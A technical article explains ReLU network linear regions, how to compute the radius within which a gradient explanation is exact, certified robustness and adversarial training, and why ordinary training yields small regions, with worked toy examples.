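# Robust Training, Linear Regions and Local Explanations of Neural Networks

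## Linear regions, certified robustness and gradient explanations

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A common way to explain a prediction is to take the gradient of the winning score with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed a little. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design, the gradient describes the model exactly within some region around the input but may be badly wrong outside it. How far a reader can rely on a gradient explanation therefore depends on the size of that region, which varies with how the network was trained.

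Research on adversarial robustness studies whether a small change to the input can flip a prediction, and research on explanation studies which input features a prediction depends on. Both rely on the same geometry, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### How a ReLU network divides its input space

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, *z*, and outputs max(0, *z*). If *z* is positive, the unit is on and outputs *z*. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero. The unit is linear in each state, and only the switch between them makes it non-linear.

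Suppose we record which units are on and which are off at some input *x*. This record is the activation pattern. While it stays the same, each layer of switches acts as a constant diagonal matrix Σ, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. With weight matrices $W_1, W_2, W_3$ and constants $b_1, b_2, b_3$, a network with two hidden layers becomes

$$f(x) = W_3\Sigma_2\big(W_2\Sigma_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 = Vx + a,$$

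where $V = W_3\Sigma_2W_2\Sigma_1W_1$ and *a* collects everything that does not multiply *x*. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out the same collapse for any number of layers. (A function with a constant term is strictly "affine", but most of the literature says "linear".) Row *c* of *V* is the gradient of the score for class *c*.

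Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The three units of the first layer receive $x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$, and output $h_1, h_2, h_3$. The three units of the second layer receive $-h_1+h_2-h_3$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The network outputs the first of these units minus the second plus the third. At the point (1, 1.1), the first layer outputs 1, 1.1 and 0, the second outputs 0.1, 1.1 and 0, and the network outputs −1. The same units stay on wherever $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, and the output there is $(x_2 - x_1) - x_2 = -x_1$. The gradient is (−1, 0), so only the first input matters there. Moving to (1, 0.9) changes the network's output by only 0.1, to −0.9, but the first unit of the second layer now receives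 −0.1 and switches off. The output becomes $-x_2$ and the gradient becomes (0, −1), so the explanation shifts entirely from the first input to the second.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Under a fixed pattern, the quantity *z* at every unit is a linear function of the input, so requiring the unit to stay on (or off) restricts inputs to a half-space, one side of a hyperplane. In a network with *N* hidden units, there are *N* such requirements, and the inputs that meet all of them form a convex polytope, which is sometimes unbounded. Because the region is convex, the straight line between any two inputs in it stays inside it. Every input has exactly one activation pattern, so the regions cover the input space without overlapping. The output is continuous across the boundary between two regions, but the gradient can jump.

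Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent meanings of "linear region" in the literature, some of which depend only on the function, not on the activation pattern of the units. Their small network has five full-dimensional activation regions but only three distinct linear functions, because some switches leave the output's formula unchanged. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) likewise notes that a deep network's function may stay linear beyond the edge of the activation region. The distance to that edge can therefore understate, but not overstate, how far the gradient holds.

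### Predictions that cannot flip nearby

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Inside one linear region it consists of flat pieces, because two linear scores are equal along a hyperplane. An adversarial example is an input moved across the boundary by a perturbation δ too small to matter to a person.

The size of a change $\delta$ to an input is usually measured with an $\ell_p$ norm, $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes to individual values, the $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Each of the 3,072 colour values can then change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value changes by 8, the $\ell_2$ distance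 is about 1.74 with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a radius means little without its norm. Each norm has a dual, $\|\cdot\|_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which measures steepness when applied to a gradient. Within $\ell_p$ distance $\varepsilon$, a linear function with gradient $w$ can change by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, state the property that most of this research is after. A classifier *F* is ε-locally robust at *x* if

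$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x') \quad \text{for all } x'.$$

This condition does not depend on the true label, so a wrong prediction can be robust. No useful classifier can satisfy it everywhere, because some inputs always lie right next to the decision boundary.

Certification means proving local robustness at a given input. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed. A verifier computes the smallest lead that the predicted class has over any rival within the ball of radius ε. If that lead is positive, the prediction cannot change within the ball. De Palma (2026) recounts in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that computing the smallest lead exactly is NP-complete. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound, which takes less computation. A positive lower bound still proves robustness, but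 a negative one is inconclusive. The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation (IBP), takes a range for every input value and propagates the ranges through the network layer by layer. Its bounds are loose because it ignores how quantities vary together. For example, if *h* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *h* − *h* between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

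Another way to certify robustness uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input. The constant is global if it covers all inputs and local if it covers only those near one point. If the scores of classes *c* and *s* have Lipschitz constants $K_c$ and $K_s$, and the score of *c* exceeds that of *s* by more than $(K_c + K_s)\varepsilon$ at some input, then *c* still scores higher than *s* everywhere within distance ε of that input. Leino and colleagues build this check into the network itself and call the result a GloRo Net. The usual metric for certified models is verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at the stated radius.

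### Adversarial training and certified training

Training for robustness aims at the worst case within the ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on an input with label *y*. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, and the two main training approaches replace it in opposite ways.

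Adversarial training runs an attack on each input and trains on the perturbed input it finds. The attack is usually projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and projects back onto the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it. Because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on that loss, typically computed by interval bound propagation (IBP).

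The practical difference is large. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared two networks of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 radius, one with ordinary adversarial training and one that learned from the first through a loss that also included an IBP term.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
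|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zero is based on ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. This is evidence that proofs are impractical for this network, but it doesn't show that the network's predictions are fragile. Its true robust accuracy lies between roughly zero and 41.99%. For the certified network, the same interval is less than one percentage point wide, but accuracy on clean images is almost twenty points lower. De Palma, who also trained certified networks from adversarially trained ones, likewise finds that making networks verifiable still lowers ordinary accuracy considerably.

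A robustness guarantee for the predicted class does not establish that the gradient stays the same nearby. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) explicitly distinguish the two properties in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, noting that a stable gradient can be large or small. For example, a one-input model with score $1000x$ that predicts "yes" when the score is positive has a constant gradient, yet lowering $x$ from 0.001 to 0 changes the answer. If the score instead zigzags between 5 and 6, the answer is always "yes", but the gradient reverses at every corner. Lee and colleagues expect robust training to help gradient stability indirectly, but this is an empirical matter and does not follow from the definitions.

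### Attributions and the range over which they hold

An attribution gives each input feature a score that is meant to explain a prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a neutral input such as a black image: the score of feature *i* is its contribution to the prediction at *x* compared with the baseline *x′*. Not every method names a baseline, and the simplest does without one. This is the input gradient, or saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers. If $S_c$ is the score for class *c*, then

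$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

For a ReLU network this is row *c* of the matrix *V*.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_ix_i$, the product is $w_ix_i$, the amount feature *i* adds to the total. In images where black has the value 0, however, the pixels of a black ball on a white background always get zero attribution, however much the prediction depends on them.

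Both methods look only at the slope where the input happens to sit. Sundararajan and colleagues show what this can miss with a network of a single unit, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it goes flat at *x* = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

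$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, which gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the gradient of a ReLU network is constant inside each linear region. The integral is therefore a sum over the regions that the line crosses, with each region's gradient weighted by the fraction of the line inside it.

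SmoothGrad averages over a cloud of points around the input instead of a line:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The reason for averaging relates directly to linear regions. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in a straight line from a photograph to a copy with slight random noise added, and tracked the derivative for one pixel. The two images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative fluctuated sharply. The researchers conjectured that these fluctuations cause the speckle in saliency maps, and judged the smoothed maps mostly by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still gives this reason for smoothing its own maps.

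These methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) attribute much of the difference to the neighbourhood each method uses. They prove that each method fits a linear function to the model, but over a different neighbourhood. SmoothGrad uses randomly distributed points around *x* with spread σ, and the input gradient is the limit as that spread goes to zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline uses the whole segment from zero to *x*, while gradient times input uses only a very short part of it next to *x*. They also prove that, unless the model is linear, a linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other.

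So it makes little sense to call an attribution faithful, full stop. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such criteria, treats faithfulness for explanations of this kind as the fit between two functions, and a fit needs a range. A strict version is this: an attribution with weights *w* is faithful at *x* over radius *r*, to within a tolerance τ, if

$$\big|f(x + \delta) - f(x) - w\cdot\delta\big| \le \tau \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\| \le r.$$

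Averaging the error over random perturbations, as some metrics do, is more lenient, since a good average can hide a rare large miss.

In the two-input network above, the gradient at (1, 1.1) meets the strict test with no error up to an $\ell_2$ radius of about 0.07, where the nearest edge of the region lies. The same gradient is off by 0.1 at (1, 0.9), and at (2, 0.1) it predicts an output of −2 when the network returns −0.1. Its value is the same whether the edge is near or far, so these errors can't be detected from the gradient alone. Since a gradient is exact only inside its region, the next questions are how large that region is and whether training can enlarge it.

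## Measuring the region in which a linear explanation is exact

The region radius, $d_B$, is the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its linear region. A short calculation from the network's weights gives this distance without sampling or an attack, so the gradient is guaranteed to be exact at least that far from the input.

### Computing the region radius

The procedure has four steps.

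1. Run the input *x* through the network and keep the value $z_j$ that each hidden unit *j* receives before its ReLU.
2. Record the activation pattern, which the signs of the $z_j$ give.
3. Hold that pattern fixed and compute the gradient $\nabla z_j$ of every hidden unit's value with respect to the input.
4. Divide each value by the size of its gradient and take the smallest result:

$$d_B(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_q}.$$

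The numerator is how far the unit's value must move before the unit switches, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that value can change as the input moves. If distances are measured in the $\ell_p$ norm, the denominator uses the dual norm, which is $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ distances and $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ distances.

The formula comes from the distance between a point and a hyperplane. Write *w* for $\nabla z_j$. Inside the region $z_j$ is linear, so a change δ brings it to zero exactly when $w\cdot\delta = -z_j$. Hölder's inequality gives $|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$, and therefore

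$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{|z_j|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Some δ always reaches this bound. In the $\ell_2$ norm it points along the gradient or against it. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm it changes every feature by the same amount, and in the $\ell_1$ norm it changes only the feature with the largest derivative. Croce and colleagues prove the formula this way for every $\ell_p$ norm. Two denominators in their printed proof have $\|w\|_p$ where the dual norm belongs, but the lemma is right. Lee and colleagues derive the $\ell_2$ version, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) also state it in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*.

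Each hyperplane extends without limit, but only part of it, or none, borders the region. The nearest point on the nearest hyperplane is always on the region's edge, because every other hyperplane is at least as far from *x*, so no other unit switches on the straight path to that point. This argument doesn't extend to the other units. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* that, for those units, the distance to the full hyperplane is only a lower bound on the distance to the part that borders the region.

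A few details matter in practice:

- A unit whose gradient is zero has a constant value throughout the region and can't switch inside it, so the minimum should skip it. Otherwise the code may divide zero by zero.
- In a convolutional network, every position of every filter counts as a separate unit.
- Max-pooling adds edges of its own, because the function can also change where a different input becomes the largest. A pool over *n* values adds *n* − 1 conditions, and Lee and colleagues recommend average pooling or convolutions with large strides instead.
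- If the code rescales its inputs, it must convert the radius back. Lee and colleagues divide pixel values by 0.3081 before feeding handwritten digits to the network, so they multiply the radius by 0.3081 afterwards.
- Pixels can't leave the range from 0 to 1, and the nearest point on a hyperplane may lie outside it. Respecting the limits can only lengthen the distances. Croce and colleagues report that doing so improved their robustness bounds by 20% on average, at the price of a small one-dimensional optimisation for each hyperplane that is still in contention.

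### Does the class change inside the region?

The edge of a region is where the gradient may change, which is usually not where the predicted class changes. To look for the class change, Croce and colleagues extend the region's own linear function without limit and compute how far away it would tie the predicted class *c* with a rival class *s*. The hyperplane formula gives this linearised boundary distance:

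$$d_D(x) = \min_{s\neq c}\frac{f_c(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V_c - V_s\|_q},$$

where $V_c$ and $V_s$ are the gradients of the two scores. For a network with one score and a threshold at zero, it is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_q$. What $d_D$ is worth depends on how it compares with $d_B$.

If $d_D \le d_B$, then $d_D$ is the exact distance to the decision boundary. Let *p* be the nearest point at which the linear function has a tie. Since *p* is no farther away than the region's edge, the network equals its linear function at *p* (by continuity if *p* is on the edge), so the network also has a tie there. Every point nearer than *p* is also in the region, and the linear function still gives *c* the highest score at those points, so the network still predicts *c*.

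If $d_D > d_B$, then $d_B$ is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. All points closer than $d_B$ are in the region, and the linear function has no tie between classes at any of them, so the predicted class stays the same. Beyond the region's edge, the network may follow a different linear function, so it may not have a decision boundary at distance $d_D$.

After ordinary training, the exact case is rare. Croce and colleagues trained nine networks this way, using three designs on each of three image collections, and could prove the exact $\ell_2$ distance for at most 1.12% of test inputs. For the convolutional networks, the share was 0.00%. The 1.12% came from a traffic-sign classifier with one hidden layer, and adding MMR, their training penalty on short distances, raised it to 99.97%. So one should assume that an ordinary network's gradient has not located the nearest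 class change unless a calculation shows that it has.

### A network with two hidden units

The difference is easy to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.2) - 1,$$

and let it predict the positive class if $f > 0$. Its units switch along the lines $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, which cut the plane into four regions.

| Region | Output | Gradient |
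|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > -2,\ x_2 \le 0.2$ | $x_1 + 1$ | (1, 0) |
| $x_1 > -2,\ x_2 > 0.2$ | $x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.8$ | (1, −4) |
| $x_1 \le -2,\ x_2 \le 0.2$ | −1 | (0, 0) |
| $x_1 \le -2,\ x_2 > 0.2$ | $-4x_2 - 0.2$ | (0, −4) |

At the origin, the hidden units receive 2 and −0.2, so only the unit that depends on $x_1$ is on. The output is 1 and the prediction is positive. Both hidden units have gradients of length 1, which gives $d_B = \min(2, 0.2) = 0.2$. The output's gradient is (1, 0), so $d_D = 1/1 = 1$. According to the gradient alone, the class changes when $x_1$ falls by 1, and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

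The true boundary is much closer. Above $x_2 = 0.2$ it is the line $x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.8 = 0$, whose distance from the origin is $1.8/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.437$. The nearest point on it is about (−0.106, 0.424), well inside the neighbouring region. Extrapolating with the gradient from the origin gives an output of 0.894 there, but the network's output is 0. The boundary's normal direction is (1, −4), so the second feature counts four times as much as the first for the nearest change of class, although the gradient at the origin gives it zero weight.

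The gradient is correct as a derivative, since $x_2$ has no effect for any change smaller than 0.2. The error is using it to answer a question about a change of 0.437.

Other inputs to the same network behave differently (all distances are $\ell_2$):

| Input | Output | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | True distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.437 |
| (−0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
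| (−1.3, 0.25) | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.121 | 0.304 |

At (−0.9, 0), $d_D$ is smaller than $d_B$, so $d_D$ is exact, and the gradient correctly picks out $x_1$. At (−1.3, 0.25), $d_D$ is too small, because the line it measures to ends before reaching the point that would be nearest. So when $d_D$ exceeds $d_B$, $d_D$ can be too large or too small, and it isn't safe to treat it as a cautious estimate.

### Searching beyond the edge

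Looking at the next region can improve a lower bound of $d_B$. Crossing an edge requires flipping the unit that switches there and recomputing the hyperplanes. Croce and colleagues do this for up to five neighbouring regions. For one digit classifier trained with MMR, this raised the average proved distance from 0.22 to 0.29. A separate verification method proved 0.69, so the prediction was safe over about three times the distance that a single region could certify.

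Fromherz and colleagues turn the idea into a complete search of a ball of radius ε. Their algorithm starts in the input's own region and queues every neighbour whose hyperplane is closer than ε. It repeats this for each queued region until it finds a decision boundary within ε or the queue is empty. From the origin of the two-unit network with ε = 0.3, it queues the region above $x_2 = 0.2$, finds that region's decision boundary at distance 0.437, outside the ball, and certifies the prediction. With ε = 0.5, the boundary is inside the ball, and the algorithm returns the point (−0.106, 0.424), where the class changes.

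The search can also end without an answer. From (−1.3, 0.25) with ε = 0.2, it finds a boundary line at distance 0.121, but the nearest point on that line lies outside the region in which the line is valid. The algorithm then returns "unknown", although the prediction is safe because the true boundary is 0.304 away. Avoiding this would require a constraint solver, which is much slower.

The search's speed depends on how many regions the ball contains. For an adversarially trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 units, Fromherz and colleagues settled 95 of 100 test inputs at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, with a median time of 0.012 seconds. With nine such layers, they settled 60, and 37 exceeded the two-minute limit. The search certifies only that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, not that the gradient does.

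### Getting every unit's gradient

Step 3 takes almost all the computation needed for $d_B$, because the formula uses the gradient of every hidden unit and back-propagation computes the gradient of only one number at a time. The first layer's gradients are the rows of its weight matrix, which are the same for every input, so only the deeper units need back-propagation.

Lee and colleagues avoid back-propagation altogether. They copy the network and replace each ReLU by multiplication by a constant, 1 if the unit is on at *x* and 0 if it is off. The copy, *g*, is linear everywhere and agrees with the original network throughout the region of *x*. For a linear function, two evaluations give a derivative:

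$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_k} = g_j(e_k) - g_j(0),$$

where $g_j$ is the value at unit *j* of the copy and $e_k$ is the input with a 1 in position *k* and 0 elsewhere. Feeding in the zero vector and all *D* of the vectors $e_k$ as a single batch gives every derivative of every unit. That makes *D* + 1 forward passes in parallel, where *D* is the number of input features, after one ordinary pass to record the pattern.

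The pattern must be frozen because the subtraction can otherwise give the wrong gradient. For the two-unit network, the copy frozen at the origin outputs 1 for the zero vector, 2 for $e_1$ and 1 for $e_2$. Subtracting the first output from the other two gives the correct gradient (1, 0). The original network outputs −2.2 for $e_2$ because its second unit switches on between the origin and $e_2$, so the same subtraction would give −3.2 instead of 0 for the second entry.

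Lee and colleagues timed the method on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits, in a network with four hidden layers of 300 units. A training step that used all 1,200 gradients took about 0.31 seconds with back-propagation and 0.027 seconds with the frozen copy, which was nearly twelve times faster. If parallel work took no extra time, 8 sequential operations would replace 6,000. The measured gain is much smaller because real hardware takes longer to process a larger batch.

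Another method for fully connected networks is to multiply the weight matrices layer by layer and keep the intermediate products. This is inefficient for convolutions because it requires writing each one out as an enormous matrix.

Large images remain a problem for all of these methods. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values, so the batch would hold 268,204 inputs. One can split the batch because the squared derivatives in an $\ell_2$ norm add up across features, but the total work stays the same. Lee and colleagues judged that finding the exact radius at this size would take too much computation without a cluster of GPUs. They instead compared gradients at sampled points near each photograph, which can reveal that a gradient is unstable but can't prove that it is stable.

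### Checking one direction or an ℓ1 ball

Often a reader cares about one particular change, such as a rise in an applicant's income. A test for a single change takes much less computation and needs no gradients of hidden units, only two forward passes, one at *x* and one at the changed input, to compare their activation patterns. If the patterns are equal, both inputs are in the same region, and because the region is convex, it also contains the entire segment between them. The network is therefore linear along that segment.

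To find how far linearity extends in that direction, Lee and colleagues double the step until the pattern changes, then bisect until the uncertainty is below $10^{-7}$. This distance can be much larger than $d_B$, which is the worst case over all directions. From the origin of the two-unit network, the pattern stays the same if $x_1$ increases by any amount or decreases by up to 2, but $x_2$ can increase by only 0.2 before it changes. An explanation restricted to the first feature is therefore exact over at least ten times the region radius.

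Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) goes beyond the first edge with ExactLine, an algorithm that splits a line segment into all the pieces on which the network is linear. Each layer's values change linearly within the pieces produced by earlier layers, so the algorithm solves directly for the points where those values reach zero. Most units never switch along the segment, and ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

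Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy loan model whose inputs are age in years and income in thousands of dollars. An applicant moves in a straight line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and $50,000. The model's formula changes at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7. Before 23.3, the gradient of the approval score is zero for both features; afterwards it is −1.7 for age and 1 for income. A gradient explanation given to the applicant at 20 would show neither effect. Dividing a line where the formula changes also allows Integrated Gradients to be computed exactly. Using the exact values, they found that the usual sampled version had average relative errors of 25–45% on three CIFAR-10 networks.

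Checking single directions can also certify a whole ball if the ball has few corners. An $\ell_1$ ball of radius ε around *x* has 2*D* corners, each of which changes one feature by +ε or −ε. Every point of the ball is a weighted average of the corners, and the region is convex, so if all the corners share the pattern of *x*, the entire ball lies inside the region. The $\ell_1$ radius is therefore the smallest of the 2*D* distances to the region's boundary along single features. For a digit image of 784 pixels, one has to check 1,568 directions. An $\ell_\infty$ ball around the same image has $2^{784}$ corners, which is too many to check, so one has to use the formula with gradients.

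The choice of norm changes the radius but, at least in one case, hardly changes how inputs rank by radius. Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.98 between the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ radii of their test digits.

### Why the region radius can understate the range

The formula for $d_B$ gives the distance at which the first unit switches, whether or not the switch affects the output. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.05)$, to the two-unit network and give it an output weight of zero. The network still computes the same function, but $d_B$ at the origin falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different values of $d_B$.

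Units with non-zero weights can cancel too. For any *z*, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so a pair of units that switch at the same place can produce no kink. Stargalla and colleagues give the exact condition for a network with one hidden layer. If *g* is the input to the ReLU of one unit in a group that switches on the same hyperplane, each unit *i* in the group has input $c_ig$ for some non-zero $c_i$, and some output weight $a_i$. The kink vanishes exactly when the sum of $a_ic_i$ over the units with positive $c_i$ equals the sum over those with negative $c_i$. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes a further cause in deeper networks. If a whole layer is off, switches in earlier layers cannot affect the output, and several adjacent regions share one function. The formula therefore gives the exact distance to the nearest jump in the output's gradient only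 if the nearest switch changes the gradient, a condition missing from Hanin and Rolnick's presentation of it.

A single edge is easy to check by flipping the unit and recomputing the output's gradient to see whether it has changed. Finding the true range is hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. A method that always found the distance to the nearest real kink would also answer that question, because the distance is infinite when there is no kink. $d_B$ instead gives a guaranteed range that takes modest computation to find but may be smaller than the true one.

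Requiring exactness may also be too strict. If the gradient changes by one part in a thousand at the edge of a region, it is no longer exact but is still a good explanation for most uses, and a network can stay nearly linear in this way across many regions. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a departure scale, the smallest perturbation at which the response differs from its linear prediction by more than a set tolerance.

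## Why linear regions are small after ordinary training

The region radius is small in an ordinary network mainly because any hidden unit can end the region by switching, and the usual training objective does not keep the switching points away from the data. Depth can reduce the radius further by making one unit switch in many places, although typical networks are far from the worst case.

### A minimum over every hidden unit

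A linear region ends where the first unit switches, so each added unit is another chance for an edge close to the input. A short probability argument gives the rate. Suppose the biases are random, each with a probability density of at most $C_{\text{bias}}$ given all the other parameters, and suppose the average size of $\nabla z_j$ is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ for every unit *j*. The hyperplane of unit *j* lies within distance *t* of the input only if $|z_j| \le t\|\nabla z_j\|$, so the unit's bias must fall in an interval of length $2t\|\nabla z_j\|$. The probability of that is at most $2C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}t$. Adding up over *N* units gives

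$$P(d_B \le t) \le 2\,C_{\text{bias}}\,C_{\text{grad}}\,N\,t.$$

At $t = 1/(4C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}N)$ the right-hand side is one half, so the average radius is at least $1/(8C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}N)$.

Hanin and Rolnick prove a bound of this form by estimating the volume of a thin tube around all the edges. Their assumptions hold for a network with random starting weights. The bound is a lower bound on region size, so regions are not much smaller than 1/*N* but could be larger.

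They tested this by training fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and measuring the distance to the nearest edge of a linear region from 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the data. The average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/*N* and 1.5/*N* throughout training, and real training or test images gave similar results. For a network with *N* = 192 hidden units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single grey level out of 255 moves the input by 0.004, which could be enough to leave the region.

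Individual distances can be far from the average. In a network with four layers of 16 units, they ranged over many orders of magnitude, so $d_B$ at a given input has to be computed rather than estimated from the number of units. It is also unclear how well the rule applies to convolutional networks, in which many units share the same weights. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results there but have not checked the details.

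### Training on outputs alone

The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, depends only on the scores that the network gives to each training input. Moving a region edge changes the loss only if it changes one of those scores. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit,

$$f_t(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)}{1 - t}, \qquad 0 < t < 1,$$

and two training examples, *x* = 0 with target 0 and *x* = 1 with target 1. The network fits both perfectly for every *t*, so any loss that compares outputs with targets is the same at *t* = 0.5 and at *t* = 0.01. The region radius at *x* = 0 is *t*, however, so it is fifty times smaller in the second case.

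Some common training techniques make linear regions even smaller. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input using the mean and spread over a batch of examples. Subtracting the mean centres the values near zero, where a ReLU switches, unless a learned shift moves them away again. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, trained digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and measured the largest sphere that fits inside the region around each test image. Batch normalisation gave the smallest spheres. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, mainly narrowed the regions at the boundaries between classes. All of these networks had test accuracies between 97.5% and 98.3%, so accuracy gives little indication of region size.

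### How depth folds the input space

A unit in the first layer switches between active and inactive at a single hyperplane. For a unit in a later layer, the switching surface is flat only inside each region that the earlier layers create. It can bend at the edges of those regions, so it may cross the same straight line several times.

The simplest example is the function

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12),$$

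which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at *x* = 1. In effect it folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. If a second layer applies *g* again, its switch at ½ occurs at two places in the original interval, ¼ and ¾. A third layer's switch occurs at four places. After *n* layers, the network has 2*n* units and $2^n$ linear pieces, each $2^{-n}$ wide. Ten layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 units, whereas a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces along a line.

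The number of linear regions can therefore grow exponentially with depth. A network with *N* hidden units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and a network whose weights are all zero has a single linear region. These limits don't determine how many regions a typical network has.

### Far fewer regions than the worst case

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to its length times the number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers. For one unit to switch many times along a segment, its value must cross zero many times. This requires either steep gradients, which make the value swing over a wide range, or a bias that happens to lie within a narrow range of oscillation. Standard initialisation makes both unlikely. The folding construction depends on such precise settings. A similar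 sawtooth network lost many of its linear pieces when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend the result to whole volumes. For a network with *D* inputs and *N* ≥ *D* hidden units, the average number of activation regions in a large enough cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

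$$\frac{(TN)^D}{D!},$$

where *T* is a constant that doesn't depend on depth. The theorem has four conditions:

- The weights have a continuous probability distribution, and no two connections share a weight.
- The biases have a continuous distribution given all the weights.
- The gradients of the hidden units are bounded on average, including their higher powers.
- The density of the biases is bounded, so they don't cluster too tightly around any value.

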